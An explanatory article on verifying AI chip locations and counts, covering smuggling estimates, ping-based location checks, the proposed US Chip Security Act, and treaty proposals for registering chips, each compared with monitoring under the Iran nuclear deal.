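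Any such figure is uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling nobody has detected. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. To get from there to a total:

total smuggled = chips in known schemes / (1 − share that stays hidden)

Estimates of total chip smuggling depend heavily on the share assumed to stay hidden, which Feldgoise illustrates with 50 and 90 percent. With an invented figure of 50,000 chips in known schemes, the total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggling stays hidden and 500,000 if 90 percent does.

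There is evidence that AI chips are smuggled on a large scale. In one case in March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is another chance to divert it. When BIS grants a licence, it approves the buyer named on the form, so it needs some way to find out where the chip goes next.

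### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Officials can check a chip's location in person, as exporting governments could check dual-use goods in Iran. But AI chips are numerous and spread across many countries, so CSET's researchers looked for a cheaper method. They compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips electronically. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all their standards for accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability.

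In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip. The chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the round trip. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

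200,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,000 km

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables follow indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in China, since even the southern Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 1,900 km away.

Officials can learn much less from a slow reply. If the round trip takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 km away, a range that includes southern China as well as all of Malaysia. The delay could mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. Replies also have to be faster near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would have to get a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out.

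Satellite positioning is more precise than estimating a chip's location from network delays, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A delay-based check also doesn't expose the chip's exact location or the data it is processing. The Decoder reported that Nvidia already offers customers optional software that uses network delays to work out which country a chip is in, though the company markets it as a tool for managing large numbers of chips.

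CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) finds that location checks would give BIS leads by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and would make smuggling more expensive. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The paper still recommends inspections for following up leads. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands. Checks on dual-use goods in Iran were less centralized, because each exporting government verified its own sales.

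But CSET also concludes that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that other analysts have paid too little attention to. One is that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the secret key it uses to prove its identity, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests.

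Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. A chip in Malaysia can be where its owner declared it while a Chinese company rents it remotely, which is why BIS needed a separate rule on remote access. End-use checks in Iran were meant to cover use as well as location.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad or transferred once there. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

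The mechanism could be a ping-based check, an inspection of the buyer's site or a formal statement from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in strength. A company statement is close to the JCPOA's end-use certificate and is only as reliable as whoever signs it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for each inspection. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, contrasts this with nuclear inspections in general rather than with the Iran deal.

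Supporters are trying to pass the act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last sign-off needed to attach three chip-export bills to it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). American Compass, a think tank that supports them, lists the Chip Security Act among the three reportedly in the Senate's version. Congress was expected to publish the final text within days. If the bill becomes law in December, the Commerce Department's deadline will be December 2027.

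The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. But Nvidia's location software is public evidence that at least a basic version of the tracking works. Some companies have also backed the bill in a letter, rejecting the argument that it would hurt American sales abroad. Supporters expect it to make sales to countries such as Malaysia easier to approve.

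Another objection, made in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, is that the checks would make chips less secure. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that could hinder how a chip works. That answers the fear that the US government could turn off a customer's chips, but any feature that responds to outside signals could still contain a flaw for hackers to exploit.

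Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, would rather see stricter vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud providers. None of these conflicts with location checks, and the November rule already includes part of the cloud monitoring. Hoefer's stronger point is that honest companies would have to pay for a system that determined smugglers might still get round.

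The act would also do little to find chips that smugglers have already delivered, because it applies only to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer once the requirement is in force.

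## Counting chips and chipmaking machines at the source

Export licences and location checks can cover only the chips that a government knows about. Some researchers therefore want an international agency to count AI chips as factories make them, much as inspectors counted centrifuge rotor tubes in Iran. The count would support a treaty limiting AI development by letting each member check that the others weren't secretly building up computing power.

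### Where the proposals come from

The Iran deal plays only a small part in this work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gave an early and detailed account of how inspectors could verify a count of chips. In a short appendix on the deal, Baker finds one new kind of monitoring, the procurement channel. Baker treats the rest, including the monitoring of centrifuge production, as standard methods that the IAEA would apply more often or in more places. Baker's plan for chips follows ordinary IAEA safeguards and the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow.

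The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, has drafted treaty articles. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A footnote to the draft's article on existing chips describes the JCPOA. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They cite missile treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents for the two articles on counting chips. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research, from March 2026, names the START missile treaty as a possible model for counting chips in person.

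Two other works use the JCPOA, but not its production monitoring. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, is interested in the deal's target for breakout time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes the JCPOA in a case study of the IAEA and notes that the US withdrawal undermined the deal. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 of the agency's general tools with possible AI versions.

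The chip proposals still resemble the deal's rotor count closely in places, probably because both adapt the same older safeguards.

### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip combines a logic chip, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which quickly supply it with data. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would monitor the factories that make either part. They would then follow the chips through testing, packaging and assembly until they were installed in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

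A factory might report fewer chips than it made. To catch this, Baker suggests installing instruments on the chipmaking machines to record their output, checking the factory's purchases of materials and watching its exits for undeclared shipments. The 1987 INF Treaty similarly allowed inspectors to weigh vehicles leaving former missile factories and x-ray some of them. But a chip, unlike a missile, fits in a briefcase, so checks at a chip factory's gate would have to be much more thorough.

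Counting memory as well as logic chips would allow a cross-check like the one between rotor tubes and bellows. Suppose each AI chip needs six memory stacks, and a packaging plant receives 66,000 stacks but reports 10,000 finished chips (invented figures). Inspectors would want to see the other 6,000 stacks, which are enough for 1,000 more chips.

Each country would also have 120 days to register its existing clusters of AI chips and move them to declared sites. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. In the revised draft, the treaty's technical body would also have to approve each move. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

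Small clusters would be exempt. The cut-off is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI chose it to fit the draft's limits on training, which ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to report runs above 10²². If 16 H100s run at half their peak 8-bit speed, they perform:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that rate, they would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an exempt cluster could therefore do some unreported training, but breaking the ban would be slow.

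The strictest rules are for chipmaking equipment. Members could normally sell one another chips, but in the revised draft every government on the treaty's executive council would have to consent to a sale of equipment. A chip is useful for only a few years, while a lithography machine can help produce chips for many more. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. Their draft also lets the council cap annual chip production, so that no member could stockpile chips before leaving.

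| Proposed for AI chips | Closest measure in the Iran deal | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and inspectors at chip factories | Seals and cameras on machines that make rotor tubes | Close |
| Register of chips, with serial numbers | Numbered inventory of rotor tubes and bellows | Close |
| Broken chips count until inspectors certify their destruction | IAEA confirms that a centrifuge has failed before Iran removes it | Close |
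| Cap on annual chip production | Limits on making new centrifuges | Close |
| Count of high-bandwidth memory | Count of bellows | Loose: only some centrifuges have bellows |
| Approval for sales of lithography machines | Procurement channel | Loose: the channel covered sales to one country |
| Access to a suspicious site within 24 hours | Access within 24 days, after an exchange of questions | Loose: the draft sets a much shorter deadline but requires a council vote |
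| Checks on what chips compute | Measurements of enrichment level | Loose: no single measurement shows what a chip is doing |

### Checking the register by random sample

Inspectors wouldn't have to look at every chip. They could pick serial numbers at random and ask the data centre to produce those chips, a method that Baker takes from earlier work on AI verification. If 1 percent of the registered chips are missing, the chance that a check of 300 finds at least one gap is:

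1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The result depends on the share of chips that are missing, and is almost the same for a register of 100,000 chips as for one of 10 million. If only 0.1 percent are missing, inspectors have to check about 3,000 chips for the same 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is gone.

That smaller share could still matter. In a register of one million H100s, 1 percent is 10,000 chips. Running at half their peak speed, they would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Even 1,000 chips would pass it in about 12 days.

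The inspectors also have to choose which chips to see and see them promptly, or the operator could bring missing chips back from elsewhere before the check. An operator might also claim to have just shipped a missing chip, so Baker suggests making sites keep each chip for a minimum time after it arrives.

Inspectors who sample chips from a register can't detect chips that were never on it. If a factory makes a million chips and registers 950,000, inspectors could find every registered chip in its place and still know nothing about the other 50,000. The proposals therefore start counting chips at the factory.

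### Chips are harder to make than centrifuges

*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that nuclear inspection and chip counting both depend on the idea that tracking one scarce resource covers most of the danger. The case for this is strong for chips, because a leading chip factory takes years to build and depends on a handful of suppliers. Iran, by contrast, made thousands of centrifuges in its own workshops despite sanctions, and it could move that work from one city to another within months.

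MIRI's notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe how concentrated the AI chip supply chain was in 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips came from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants could run. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Two or three companies dominated high-bandwidth memory. Brundage thinks this supply chain is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers.

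That advantage may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates that the industry could become too spread out to control between about 2032 and 2036. Ansari also estimates that developing and widely installing monitoring features inside chips would take roughly six to eight years or more. If the work had begun in 2026, those features would be common between about 2032 and 2034, with little time to spare. A registry could start sooner because it needs no new kind of chip.

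Chips also far outnumber centrifuges. Reuters found about 30 times as many H200s waiting in Hong Kong as Iran had centrifuges installed in June 2025.

Ansari also notes that border guards can detect radioactive material but not chips. But unused rotor tubes aren't radioactive either. The Iran deal provided for monitoring the places that make them, and MIRI proposes doing the same for chips.

### Counting the chips already sold

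Factory monitoring can't account for chips that shipped before it began. Iran's declared centrifuges were at a few sites that inspectors already knew, while companies, universities and governments around the world own AI chips.

MIRI acknowledges in *Article V Chip Consolidation* that a first count would be hard. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find because of its size and power use, and finding one with 10,000 is probably manageable. MIRI is unsure about 1,000 and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100, though its own threshold is 16.

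Governments could require owners to report their chips. They could then check the reports against distributors' sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. These methods should work well against private owners hiding chips from their government, but MIRI concedes that they work badly if the government itself is hiding them. Finding the missing chips would then depend on foreign intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites.

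Hidden chips go out of date, so a mistake in the first count matters a little less each year, as long as nobody adds new chips to the hidden stock. But this assumes that old chips don't become more useful as AI methods improve.

### The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work

Inspectors in Iran measured the enrichment level as well as counting centrifuges, because the count alone could not show whether Iran was making reactor fuel or bomb material. AI chips raise the same problem, since most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one, as MIRI points out. But a data centre's output has no equivalent of the enrichment level that would show inspectors which of the two the chips are doing.

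The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look at how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's permitted uses from its forbidden ones, and how deeply it is integrated into ordinary industry. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies their work to AI. Biotechnology is hard to monitor on both counts, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The article places large AI clusters between the easy and hard cases. A building with thousands of advanced chips is easy to recognise, but finding out what the chips are doing may require inspectors to see company secrets or military data.

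MIRI's draft offers several ways round this. Data centres would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the work to check. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic. Another option is to slow the connections between chips, because in 2025 training needed much faster connections than running a finished model did. If none of this gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

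These methods are less mature than counting. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the operator wasn't trying to disguise it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but might be able to within a few years if they install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that all sides trust to run confidential checks.

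Scher and colleagues admit that inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether someone was using a finished model for dangerous work, such as AI research, than to detect new training. They thought this mattered less because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up such research much, but models have improved a great deal since then.

A government that expelled inspectors would also have its chips installed and ready. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at half speed, could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. That limit is deliberately cautious, so passing it would not mean that someone had built a dangerous system. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing power to train. Brundage argues that nobody knows how long an AI breakout would take. It could take months or only minutes, whereas the Iran deal aimed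 for about a year's warning.

### Fewer chips may soon do the same work

AI differs most from enrichment in that no physical law fixes how much computing a given ability requires, and researchers keep finding ways to use less. Better centrifuges didn't change the amount of separative work needed to produce a bomb's worth of enriched uranium.

Suppose the number of chips needed for some dangerous ability halves every year (an invented rate). A project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years. By MIRI's estimates, intelligence agencies could probably find the larger project but might miss the smaller one. A cheater could also divide the chips among several buildings. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents.

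MIRI would respond by lowering the limits as methods improved and by banning research that makes training more efficient. The Iran deal also restricted research on advanced centrifuges, but inspectors could count the test machines, while a better training method may exist only as a few pages of code. MIRI hopes interviews and whistleblowers would expose forbidden research, because probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skills for it.

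Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, including fast algorithmic progress and training spread over many sites, and still thought that rules for data centres could become verifiable. This is encouraging, but on those assumptions inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Even an accurate chip count could become a poorer guide to what the chips' owners can do.

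### Would powerful countries and companies agree?

The United States and China, which would lead MIRI's proposed coalition, are under nothing like the sanctions that led Iran to accept monitoring.

Under paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the JCPOA's provisions apply only between Iran and the deal's other parties and set no precedent for any other state. Countries can still copy the measures in a new treaty, but nobody can cite the Iran deal to argue that they have to.

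According to Baker's history, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let inspectors in, although neither was under sanctions like Iran's. Both sides gained because the duties were mutual. Strong inspection systems also tended to grow out of weaker ones. The two countries allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. On this view, a modest chip registry could be a first step towards stricter monitoring.

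Private ownership need not prevent inspections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American chemical companies accept inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspecting data centres would also not require an organisation of unprecedented size. Baker estimated in 2023 that there were between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, a number that has since grown, while the IAEA was carrying out about 2,900 inspections a year.

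Military and intelligence data centres would be harder to include. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors use less intrusive methods there, but they recognise that other countries might find this unfair. The exception would also leave the weakest checks at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

For now, no organisation has the power to demand any of this information. Krawec rates detailed hardware inventories as having low feasibility for that reason, though the idea is sound. MIRI argues in a reply on LessWrong that not every country would need to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, factories and cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. But such a coalition would need both the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for an agreement did not yet exist.
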